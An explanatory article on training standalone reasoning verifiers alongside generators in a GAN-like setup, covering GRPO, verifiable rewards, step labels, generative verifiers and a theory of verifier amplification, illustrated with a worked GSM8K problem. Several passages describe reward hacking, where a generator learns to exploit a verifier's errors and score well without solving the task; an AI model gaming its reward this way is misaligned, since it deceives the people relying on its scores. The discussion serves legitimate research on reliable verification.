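# Training a standalone verifier for reasoning against a generator, in the style of GANs

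## What do a generator, a verifier and a discriminator do?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Given a problem, it can act as a *generator*, writing a solution with reasoning steps and usually a final answer. It can also act as a *verifier*, reading a problem and a proposed solution and judging whether the solution is correct. The verifier's *verdict* is its accept-or-reject decision or its score. Some verifiers, called *generative verifiers*, write out their checking before they reach a verdict.

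Researchers usually train a verifier to help a generator. A more ambitious idea is to train a large, general model mainly to check reasoning, and to improve it by pairing it with a generator that also improves. This pairing is modeled on the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique from image generation in which two neural networks train against each other. The network that acts as the judge, called the *discriminator*, is easy to mistake for a verifier but does a different job.

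### One problem and three solutions

Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? This problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced the set along with an early verifier. Here are three ways of answering the problem.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
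|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Jeff has four shares and Brad has one, so there are five equal shares. | Jeff has four shares and Brad has one, so there are five equal shares. | Jeff has four times as much, so there are four equal shares. |
| Step 2 | One share is 100 ÷ 5 = 20 dollars. | One share is 100 ÷ 5 = 25 dollars. | One share is 100 ÷ 4 = 20 dollars. |
| Step 3 | Jeff has 4 × 20 = 80 dollars. | Jeff has 4 × 25 = 100 dollars. | Jeff has 4 × 20 = 80 dollars. |
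| Final answer | 80 (right) | 100 (wrong) | 80 (right) |
| First false step | none | step 2 | step 1 |
| Proper verdict | accept | reject | reject |

Solution B is based on a real mistake by a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which set up the equation for this problem correctly but then gave Brad's share as 25 dollars. Solution C is made up. It uses the wrong number of shares and then divides incorrectly (100 ÷ 4 is 25), but the two errors cancel, so its final answer is correct.

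A verifier should accept A, reject B and C, and ideally locate the fault in each rejected solution. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines a verifier as returning the first faulty step when the reasoning is faulty, which is step 2 for B and step 1 for C. A verifier makes a *soundness error* if it accepts faulty reasoning such as C, and a *completeness error* if it rejects sound reasoning such as A.

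Training or testing a verifier requires labels for solutions like these. An *outcome label* is one mark for the whole solution, while a *step label* is a mark for each reasoning step. Outcome labels are easy to produce when the problem has a known answer, because a short program can compare the final number with the answer key. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training data this way, and noted that some solutions count as correct because they reach the right answer, even though their reasoning is flawed. This method gives A and C the same label.

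Step labels separate A from C, but someone has to read every line to produce them. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of verifiers on difficult open-ended mathematics, human annotators labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by leading models of the time and found 780 incorrect. A solution counted as correct only if every step was. Under this strict rule, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 correct solutions out of 72, even though more than half of its steps were correct.

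It is unclear how to mark a step that comes after an error. Step 3 of Solution B, for example, multiplies 4 by 25 correctly but starts from a wrong number. One common convention is to stop marking at the first false step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) accordingly defines a step's score as the probability that the step is correct, given that all the steps before it are, and multiplies these scores to get the probability that the whole solution is correct. With three steps at 0.9 each, the product is about 0.73. With ten, it is about 0.35, so a long solution can score well at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

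*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) treats solutions like C, which reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, as a central weakness of judging mathematical work by its final answer. Most of the flaws it found were logical fallacies or guesses. More recent models still produce such solutions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. They counted a claim as false only if the solution committed to it, so a model could try an approach and drop it without penalty. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were clean, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with an error in the reasoning. Roughly one in six of the right answers was therefore like C. This figure is approximate because 16 of those 24 labels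 rest on the lead author's own adjudication.

### Choosing solutions and rewarding them

A verdict can be used in two ways. The simpler is to choose among attempts: the generator writes many solutions to the same problem, the verifier scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 attempts per problem. On the problem of Jeff and Brad, their larger verifier picked a solution whose final answer was 80, while their smaller one picked a solution that gave Jeff $400, though the total was only $100. Choosing doesn't change the generator, so a bad verdict results in only one bad answer.

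The other use is to reward the generator during training. A bad verdict does more harm here, because training adjusts the generator's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour whatever earned the reward. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) organises much of the field around this split between spending computation when answering and changing the model through training. It also gives the usual names for the two styles of judging. An *outcome reward model* scores the final outcome, and a *process reward model* scores the reasoning that leads to it.

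Training by reward is *reinforcement learning*. For language models it is less mysterious than it sounds, and a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, takes only a few lines to describe. The team at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

1. Take a question and have the generator write a group of different solutions to it. DeepSeek used 64.
2. Give each solution a score.
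3. Subtract the group's average score from each one, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the solution's *advantage*.
4. Adjust the weights so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Limits on each adjustment keep the generator from lurching, or from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

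Earlier methods needed a second model, often about as large as the generator, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which simplifies the procedure, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025).

With the same questions, solutions and algorithm, different scores can change what the generator learns. Suppose the group consists of Solution A, Solution C and two copies of Solution B, and each solution scores 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.5. A and C each get an advantage of +1 and the two copies of B get −1, so training pushes the generator equally toward solutions like A and solutions like C. If a careful verifier does the scoring instead and rejects C, only A scores 1 and the average falls to 0.25. A's advantage rises to about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6, so the generator now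 learns to write fewer solutions like C.

If every solution in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the scores. This happens when problems are much too hard or much too easy. Rewarding individual steps can help, because two solutions with wrong answers may still make their first mistake at different points. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this variant, using a learned model to score each step.

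Reinforcement learning can also train the verifier. In *STRIDE* (2026), a generative verifier writes an assessment of each step and the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if its overall judgement matches the known label and 0 otherwise.

### Rewards from an answer key

The most reliable source of scores, when it exists, is an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train open language models after their initial training on text, named this approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The reward comes from a simple checking function instead of a learned model. For a GSM8K problem, the function compares the last number the generator wrote with the known answer. The generator gets a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise. The same method works for instructions that a program can test, such as a constraint on the format of a reply.

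The first gains were modest. Training on a mix of about 30,000 such prompts raised the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve. The approach still spread, and by August 2025 the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) reported that most RLVR systems, including the well-known reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, used GRPO. The reward has hardly changed, and *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still defines it as 1 if the extracted answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

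Papers on RLVR often use "verifier" for the checking function, which is a few lines of code and reads none of the reasoning. Here, the word means a model that reads the solution. A checking function is hard to fool about whether a final answer of 80 matches the correct answer, but it gives A and C the same reward, and it is useless where nobody can write down the answer in advance. A learned verifier could in principle reject C, and could judge a proof or a legal argument. But it can also be wrong, and a generator in training may learn to exploit its mistakes and score well without doing the task correctly, which is called *reward hacking*.

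### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014 to train a neural network to produce realistic data, especially images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. A second network, the discriminator, receives either a real image from the training set or one made by the generator, and estimates the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this as a game between two players and compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

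Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. First, the training program adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it sorts a batch of real and generated images more accurately. This is ordinary learning from labelled examples, and the program can label each image automatically according to whether it came from the collection or the generator. Then the program keeps the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's weights so that the generated images score as more probably real. Because the discriminator is itself a network, the program can calculate how each small change to an image would alter the score, and it uses that information to correct the generator. Formally, the two networks push a single quantity in opposite directions. If training goes well, the images get better because the discriminator gets harder to fool. *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes in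 its history of the technique that only the generator is used after training.

A discriminator learns to judge where an example came from, whereas a verifier judges whether it is right. The difference hardly matters for pictures of faces, because an image only has to look as though it came from the collection of real photographs. It matters a great deal for reasoning. Suppose that a language model wrote Solution A, which is correct, and that a teacher wrote Solution C, which is wrong but was included in a collection of human solutions. A perfect discriminator would mark A as generated and C as real, while a perfect verifier would accept A and reject C.

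Attempts to apply GANs to reasoning have to deal with this difference. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) stays close to the original GAN. Its discriminator reads short slices of reasoning and estimates the probability that each comes from a *reference solution* (a known-good solution or expert demonstration) rather than from the model in training. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) describes joint training in which the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from generated ones, while the generator learns to raise the verifier's score. But a solution can be both correct and generated, and more of the generator's solutions will be both as it improves.

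Still, the verifier may benefit if the generator improves alongside it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) points out that a fixed generator limits the verifier, because a verifier trained on poor samples may learn their quirks and little about correctness in general.

The proposal is therefore to build a *standalone verifier*, which has its own weights and works with any generator. It would be built at *foundation level*, meaning that it would be a large, general model trained mainly to check solutions across many domains. A generator would train alongside it and learn to write solutions that the verifier accepts, while the verifier would learn to judge the generator's newest and most convincing solutions. The verifier is the main model to keep after training, whereas a GAN keeps the generator and discards the discriminator.

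## Why train a model mainly to check?

Models have recently improved faster at code than at writing or consulting, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks this is because some results are much easier to check than others. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported in April 2026 that he considers a task well suited to automation if a machine can verify the result, even if no one can specify how to do it.

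A dependable general verifier would be a way around this limit. People who want good verifiers for this reason still disagree about whether to build one large verifier or many small ones, and whether checking should be the main thing a verifier is trained to do.

### Who has proposed it

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024) named this idea "verifier engineering" in *Search, Verify and Feedback*. They describe it as following two earlier stages of machine learning. In the first, experts decided by hand which features of the data a program should look at. Deep learning made that unnecessary, and the work shifted to collecting and labelling large amounts of data. Guan and colleagues argue that this second approach is now reaching its practical limits, because good human labels are expensive and people struggle to give guidance that would still improve a strong model. They want automated verifiers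 to provide that guidance instead. A model would write candidate responses, verifiers would evaluate them, and the results would either change the model's weights or steer its answers.

The proposal is to use a collection of verifiers. A code interpreter might run a program, a set of rules might check its format, and a learned model might score how helpful the explanation is. A function would then combine the results to suit the goal. The argument for this, drawn from learning theory, is that several weak verifiers can add up to a reliable one. That depends on the verifiers making different mistakes. Ten language models trained on similar text may well all miss the same subtle error, in which case acceptance by all ten is little better evidence of correctness than acceptance by one.

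Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, come closer to a single general verifier. They take an example of a right answer with faulty reasoning from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model. The published solution to a mathematics problem assumed without proof that a certain polynomial had the form *x*² − *c*, and they estimate that it would have earned 5 points out of 7 in a competition. To reward whole arguments, they suggest fine-tuning a generative verifier to evaluate solutions and letting it consult reference solutions, textbook chapters and tools such as Mathematica. They see data as the main obstacle, since a large set of open-ended problems such as proofs would probably need a lot of human annotation.

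Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, so this verifier would be an adapted generator. A model could in principle learn to check from the start of its training. Two proposals are far too few to show whether any public model has been trained this way.

Xiang and colleagues also only partly support the case for a standalone verifier. They spend most of their paper arguing for "meta chain-of-thought", in which one model learns to write out the exploration, checking and backtracking behind a finished solution. They expect a single model to search more efficiently because it can see all its earlier attempts, and they hope reinforcement learning will lead it to new ways of reasoning.

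The best-known version of the idea is the "universal verifier" that press reports attributed to OpenAI from August 2025, but it also has the least public evidence. The reports described a language model that would grade another model's answers by researching them in various sources, so that reinforcement learning could work in every field. Commentators connected it with OpenAI's gold-medal-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

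OpenAI's researchers have been less specific. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three people behind the result, Alex Wei said the early sign of success was progress on "hard-to-verify tasks", whereas earlier reinforcement learning had mostly relied on verifiable rewards. Noam Brown said the techniques were general and the team had used or planned to use them in other systems. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, not in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists to grade each final proof, and all of them judged the proofs correct.

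These statements are consistent with a strong learned verifier, but also with other sources of reward. So is OpenAI's statement in the GPT-5 system card that it trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 The Decoder still called the universal verifier a rumour and noted that nothing had shipped. That isn't strong evidence against its existence, since a company can use a verifier in training for years without selling it.

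### Is checking easier than solving?

All these proposals assume that a model can be better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them. The size of this advantage is called the *generation-verification gap*. A generator can learn a good deal from a verifier no more capable than itself when the gap is wide, but with no gap, the verifier can't tell which of the generator's attempts are good.

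Some problems are clearly easier to check than to solve. Finding the best move in the middle of a board game can take an enormous amount of computation, while recognising a won position takes almost none. For the problem of Jeff and Brad, the difference is small. We can confirm the answer without working out the number of shares, because 80 is four times 20 and the two add up to 100. But this checks only the answer, so it would pass Solution C, whose two errors cancel out. Catching those errors requires going through the reasoning line by line.

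There is no general proof that such a gap exists for reasoning. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that whether solving is fundamentally harder than checking is a major open problem in theoretical computer science, so they turn to experiments. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and tested it at intervals on 500 competition problems. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from about 20% to about 40% during training. When the final model made 64 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for close to 85% of problems.

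They read this as a persistent gap between generator and verifier, but the 85% is the score a perfect verifier would achieve by picking out the right attempt every time. It shows that the attempts include correct solutions, but not that any model can identify them. The same experiment also tried taking the most common answer among 64 attempts, which needs no answer key. After only 15% of the training, the model using this method beat the fully trained model's single attempts, so a very crude method can capture some of the gain. It is less clear how much of the rest a learned verifier can capture, and Xiang and colleagues point out that trained verifiers still fall well short of the perfect one.

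They also warn that verification may be as hard as generation, or harder. Their example of a difficult problem, from the 2011 IMO, shows how this can happen. A line turns about one of a finite set of points, no three of which are collinear. Whenever the line meets another point, that point becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to prove that, for any such set, the line can start in a position from which every point becomes the pivot infinitely often. Only a handful of the 600 or so contestants succeeded, although the proof needs no advanced mathematics and Xiang and colleagues sketch it in a few sentences.

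The sketch is short but hard to check, because it never states that the turning line always keeps the same number of points on each side, except when it changes pivot. The key step doesn't follow without this fact, which is also the insight that makes the problem hard. A verifier that lacks it can reject the sketch as incomplete or accept it on trust, but can't tell whether the argument can be repaired. A proof that spells everything out would be much easier to check, so how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one depends on how the solution is written as well as on the problem.

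The gap can also close as generators improve. On easy sets such as GSM8K, advanced models now seem to achieve in one attempt what once took many, and Xiang and colleagues concede that the same could happen elsewhere with larger models and more training. A verifier is most useful on problems that the generator solves occasionally, because selecting among attempts helps little when nearly all of them are correct and can't help when none are.

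Some evidence suggests that it is worth improving the verifier separately from the generator. Xiang and colleagues collect results showing that verifiers improved when they could reason in writing before giving a verdict, and improved further when they took a majority vote over several such attempts. With the generator held fixed, accuracy also rose steadily each time the verifier's training data grew by a constant factor. These results suggest that verification is itself a computational problem, to which a model can devote more or less effort. This is probably the best argument for making the verifier large, because it implies that using a small add-on to a generator gives up some accuracy.

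### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. This verifier is good on problems of moderate difficulty, but how far a user can trust its acceptances depends on how often the generator is right. The table shows this effect for 1,000 attempts at problems of increasing difficulty.

| Correct attempts | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
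|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. What changes is the supply of wrong solutions. When only 1% of attempts are correct, there are 99 wrong attempts for each correct one, and a tenth of them get through. In general, if a share *p* of attempts is correct and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, then the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

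*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

Rates like those in the lower rows are realistic. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions from *Hard2Verify*, 4 were correct. If this verifier judged them, only about a third of the solutions it accepted would be correct.

Soundness errors matter much more than completeness errors here. In the last row, removing every completeness error, so that the verifier accepts all 10 correct solutions, raises the share of accepted solutions that are correct only from 8% to 9%. To get back to 69%, the verifier has to make fewer soundness errors, accepting about 0.4% of wrong solutions instead of 10%. So when correct solutions become 20 times rarer, the verifier must accept wrong ones about 25 times less often to keep its acceptances equally trustworthy.

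Combining verifiers, as Guan and colleagues propose, helps a lot if their errors are independent. When 1% of attempts are correct, solutions that pass two such verifiers are correct 45% of the time, and solutions that pass three are correct 88% of the time. However, only 73% of correct solutions pass all three. If all three verifiers make the same mistakes, solutions that pass them are correct only 8% of the time, the same as with one verifier.

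This is a problem for training, because a learned verifier is most needed on hard problems without an answer key, where most of the solutions it accepts may be wrong. If only 1% of solutions are correct and the verifier's verdicts serve as rewards, 92% of the rewarded solutions are wrong. Training may still make progress, because each correct solution has a 90% chance of a reward and each wrong one only a 10% chance. But the verifier's errors are unlikely to be random. It will tend to accept particular kinds of wrong solutions, and the generator can learn to produce more of them, which is a form of reward hacking. Holding these rates at 90% and 10% is also optimistic, since hard problems are presumably harder to check.

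This arithmetic is a good reason to put a lot of resources into a verifier, since cutting soundness errors from 10% to 0.4% will be difficult. It is also a reason to doubt that one verifier could reach that level in every field. Starting with problems that the generator sometimes solves, and moving to harder ones as the generator improves, would keep the verifier near the top of the table for longer.

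### A theory of verifiers that amplify

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea. It analyzes what a verifier can learn when the solutions it checks depend on its own earlier verdicts, and how much a weak generator gains from the verifier. Earlier theory, including *On Learning Verifiers*, assumed that solutions come from a fixed distribution, which does not hold when a generator reacts to the verifier.

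In this setting, the verifier receives problems with solutions one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each solution, it names the first faulty step or declares that there is none. An expert then gives the correct answer. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it names a step too late or misses the fault altogether, and a completeness mistake if it names a step too early. The learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and discards those that the expert's labels rule out.

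The number of mistakes a learner must make depends heavily on which kind it is allowed to make. With 1,024 candidate verifiers, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A learner that may never accept a faulty step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate would, and in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct reasoning. This happens when each candidate rejects a single, different solution, so the learner must reject every solution until the expert clears it. If the learner may make one soundness mistake, meaning it accepts faulty reasoning once, it can in this case accept every solution until the expert points out the faulty one, which identifies the perfect verifier.

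Most sets of candidates are less extreme. For any given limit on soundness mistakes, Balcan and colleagues define a number called the *soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension*. They prove that a learner can always stay within the limit while making at most this many mistakes in total, and that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, and they have different consequences when it works with a generator. If it accepts a false step, later steps build on the error. If it rejects a correct step, the system can usually ask the generator to try again.

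Their main result concerns a system that does this. The generator proposes next steps until the verifier accepts one, and then the system moves on to the following step. If the verifier rejects too many proposals in a row, the system gives up and outputs "I don't know". The generator can be very weak, because it only needs some minimum chance α of proposing a correct next step whenever all the steps so far are correct.

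On its own, a generator with a 20% chance of getting each step right writes a fully correct ten-step solution about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 35 proposals per step, the number the paper's formula gives for a failure rate below 1%, the system completes a correct solution more than 99% of the time. The system can also use several generators, as long as at each step at least one of them has the required chance of getting it right. For example, one might supply the calculus and another the geometry.

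A learned verifier makes mistakes, and they compound over many steps. If the verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, each accepted step is correct 69% of the time, and all ten steps are correct only about 2.5% of the time. That is far better than one in ten million, but still too low for anyone who needs a reliable answer. To bring the chance of a faulty solution down to about 1%, the verifier could accept only about one in 4,400 wrong steps.

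The theorem therefore bounds the two failures separately. Let *M*<sub>s</sub> and *M*<sub>c</sub> be the most soundness and completeness mistakes that the learning method can make, and let ε be an overall error target. With high probability over the training, the system gives a faulty solution on at most a fraction ε*M*<sub>s</sub>/(*M*<sub>s</sub> + *M*<sub>c</sub>) of new problems. If the method can make 1 soundness mistake and 99 completeness mistakes, and ε is 10%, this bound is 0.1%. The completeness mistakes raise the share of problems on which the system answers "I don't know" by at most 9.9 percentage points, on top of the problems that the generator can't solve. A user in medicine or law would probably accept these extra "I don't know" answers in exchange for fewer faulty solutions.

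Balcan and colleagues also show why the verifier should learn from its own interactions with the generator. Suppose it learned only from recordings of a generator working with a perfect verifier. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so the recordings never include what the generator does after such a rejection. In their example, the generator often responds to one by proposing a particular wrong step that almost never appears in the recordings. A verifier trained on the recordings must then either reject correct steps at a rate that more recordings don't reduce, or accept wrong steps far more often than a verifier trained interactively. The example is artificial, and how often real language models behave this way is an empirical question.

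This lends limited support to training a verifier alongside a generator, as in a GAN, because the generator in the theorem doesn't learn from one problem to the next. It responds to verdicts while working on a problem, but its weights never change. The limits on the number of mistakes would still hold if the generator learned, because they apply to any sequence of solutions. But the guarantee for new problems assumes that the generator stays the same during and after training, so it would not cover a generator trained to win the verifier's approval, which could learn to reward hack.

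The other assumptions are also strong. One of the candidate verifiers must agree with the expert about every step, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It must be possible to judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. The expert must also reject steps that are true but make no progress, since otherwise a solution could be correct at every line and never reach an answer. New problems must come from the same distribution as the training problems, so the theorem does not guarantee that a verifier trained on algebra will work on contracts. The results are proofs, with no experiments on language models.

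Training also takes the expert's time, since a single problem in the ten-step example could require up to 350 step labels. Balcan and colleagues describe a way to avoid this when a problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data contains all of them. A program can then label each proposed step by looking for it in those solutions. This suits puzzles with few solutions better than theorems that can be proved in many ways.

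## How is a verifier trained?

Balcan and colleagues assume an expert who can always identify the first faulty step. Developers rarely have one, so they get labels from an answer key, paid annotators, a program or another model. The source matters because a verifier can only learn distinctions that are present in its labels. In the simplest setting, the generator only supplies solutions for the verifier to judge and is not rewarded for fooling it.

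### Labels from an answer key

Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier at OpenAI in 2021, starting from GPT-3. They first fine-tuned a generator on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and they used the answer key to give each solution an outcome label. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone reading them. They then trained a second copy of the generator to predict the labels.

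The generator was trained for only two passes through the problems. After that, its solutions started to become too similar to one another, and a verifier must learn from many different correct and incorrect solutions.

The verifier reads a solution one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and estimates after each token how likely the solution is to be correct. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and a target. The target is 1 at every token if the solution's answer is right and 0 at every token if it is wrong, so the correct first step of Solution B has a target of 0 and the false steps of Solution C have a target of 1. The verifier can learn that a step is bad only because such steps tend to appear in solutions with wrong answers.

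When this verifier chose among 100 of its solutions, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues compared the gain to that from making the model 30 times larger. Extrapolating from their results without a verifier, they estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems. That estimate proved far too high, since the smaller Tulu model solved more than 80% with about a million times fewer parameters.

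Two results suggested that the verifier wasn't following the reasoning closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. Accuracy also rose only until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then fell, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

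### Labels from people

Two years later, a team at OpenAI paid people to label the steps (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). The team started from GPT-4 and used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. A neutral step was valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading.

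Annotators first had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time, and more test questions appeared among their ordinary work. They produced 1,085,590 labels. After the team removed quality checks and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. Cobbe and colleagues had roughly as many labels, but here a person had to read and judge every step.

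The verifier learned to predict the label at the end of each step, and a solution's score was the probability that every step was correct. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat majority voting and a verifier trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

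This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. More human labels would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used their best step verifier, a large model, to label solutions instead, and trained smaller verifiers on identical sets of them. Step labels again gave clearly better results. The experiment also separated the effects of two weaknesses of the answer key. The small verifiers did better with one label per solution from the large verifier than with labels from the answer key, because the large verifier could catch solutions like C. They did better still when it labelled each step, which also showed where the error was.

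The location of the first error matters most on hard problems. If a generator fails 95% of the time, learning that one more solution is wrong provides only about 0.07 bits of information, because we already expected it to be wrong. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first error provides another 3.3 bits. This may explain why an earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues, on grade-school problems, found little difference between the two kinds of label, although Lightman and colleagues attribute that result more to the small number of step labels in the study.

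Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their annotators wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly. They estimated from the small-scale experiments that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The method resembles adversarial training, except that the generator never changed. They also tried repeatedly retraining the model that selected the solutions, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better.

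A step label still doesn't include the reason a step is wrong. A verifier trained on such labels can identify step 2 of Solution B as wrong, but its training data doesn't include an explanation that 100 divided by 5 is 20.

### Step labels without annotators

Few developers can pay for 800,000 labels. The usual substitute is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a generator write several endings, and label the step with the fraction that reach the known answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight endings per step.

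This fraction measures how promising a step is, not whether it is correct. By the end of step 2, Solution C has miscounted the shares and divided wrongly, but it has arrived at 20 dollars for one share. Nearly any ending will then reach the correct answer, 80, by multiplying by four, so step 2 would get a label close to 1. The label also depends on the model that writes the endings. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that such labels can be too high when the model corrects an earlier error, since a wrong step then leads to right answers.

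How much this matters depends on what the verifier is for. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifiers trained on sampled endings, on the judgements of a 72-billion-parameter language model, and on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. For choosing the best of eight solutions, sampled endings gave the highest average score and human labels the lowest. For finding the faulty step, human labels did best, despite being the smallest dataset, and sampled endings did worst. This makes sense because the first test counts only final answers, and sampled endings measure the chance of reaching the right one.

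More recent research has tried to improve automatic labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes from comparative studies that automatic step labels can still be worse than human ones. It also finds that they become more reliable when only the labels on which different methods agree are kept. Kamoi and colleagues (cited in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) train step verifiers with labels from formal verification tools instead of annotators. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor known answers.

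### Verifiers that write out their checks

A language model trained to output a score doesn't use its ability to write. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2025) therefore trains verifiers to produce text. In the simplest version, the model reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and is trained to answer "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for wrong ones, using the usual next-token prediction objective. The verifier's score is the probability it gives to "Yes".

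With this change alone, the verifier did about as well as a conventional classifier or slightly better. The larger gain came from having the verifier write out a check of the solution before answering. A single check can contain mistakes, so the verifier writes 32 and averages the probability of "Yes" at the end of each. For example, if three checks gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be 0.6.

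One test problem shows why it helps for a verifier to write out its reasoning. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services at $10 a month each, and gets 20% off two of them for buying them together. The solution being checked applied the discount to $10 instead of $20, as if the two services cost $10 together. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the two services cost $16, not $8 as in the solution, and gave it a score of 0.0015.

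The verifier needs written checks to learn from. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues generated them with Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also written the solutions, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so they also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the checks. They left the reference out when they trained the verifier. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on these checks raised accuracy on GSM8K to 91.7%, compared with 87.8% for one trained on checks written without a reference.

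| Task | Generator alone | With the generative verifier | Solutions to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and spelling puzzles | 5.0% | 45.3% | 32 |
| GSM8K | 73.0% | 93.4% | 16 |
| MATH, with a verifier trained on GSM8K | 28.0% | 44.6% | 32 |

The last row is the most interesting because the verifier was trained only on grade-school problems but judged solutions to competition problems. Written checks explain only part of the rise from 28.0% to 44.6%, since any decent verifier gains something from having 32 solutions to choose from. But a classifier trained on the same problems needed all 32 solutions to reach the accuracy that the generative verifier reached with five. The written checks take a lot of computation, since 32 checks for each of 32 solutions is 1,024 checks per problem.

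Written checks also seem to reduce the number of labels a verifier needs. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained a generative step verifier on only 8,000 step labels, and the verifier beat classifiers trained on far more. *GenPRM* (2025) combined written checks with sampled endings and ran code as part of the checks to test the steps.

Selecting checks by their verdicts doesn't guarantee that their reasoning is sound. A check that rejects Solution B because of its first step, which is correct, will still pass the filter. Such a check has the same problem as Solution C.

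### Learning from a better-informed copy

Errors in a solution are much easier for a model to find when it can compare the solution with a reference, because it doesn't have to work out the problem itself. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this advantage to train a verifier. One copy of a model, the teacher, sees the reference solution. Another copy, the student, sees only the problem and the attempted solution, and learns to give the feedback that the teacher would give.

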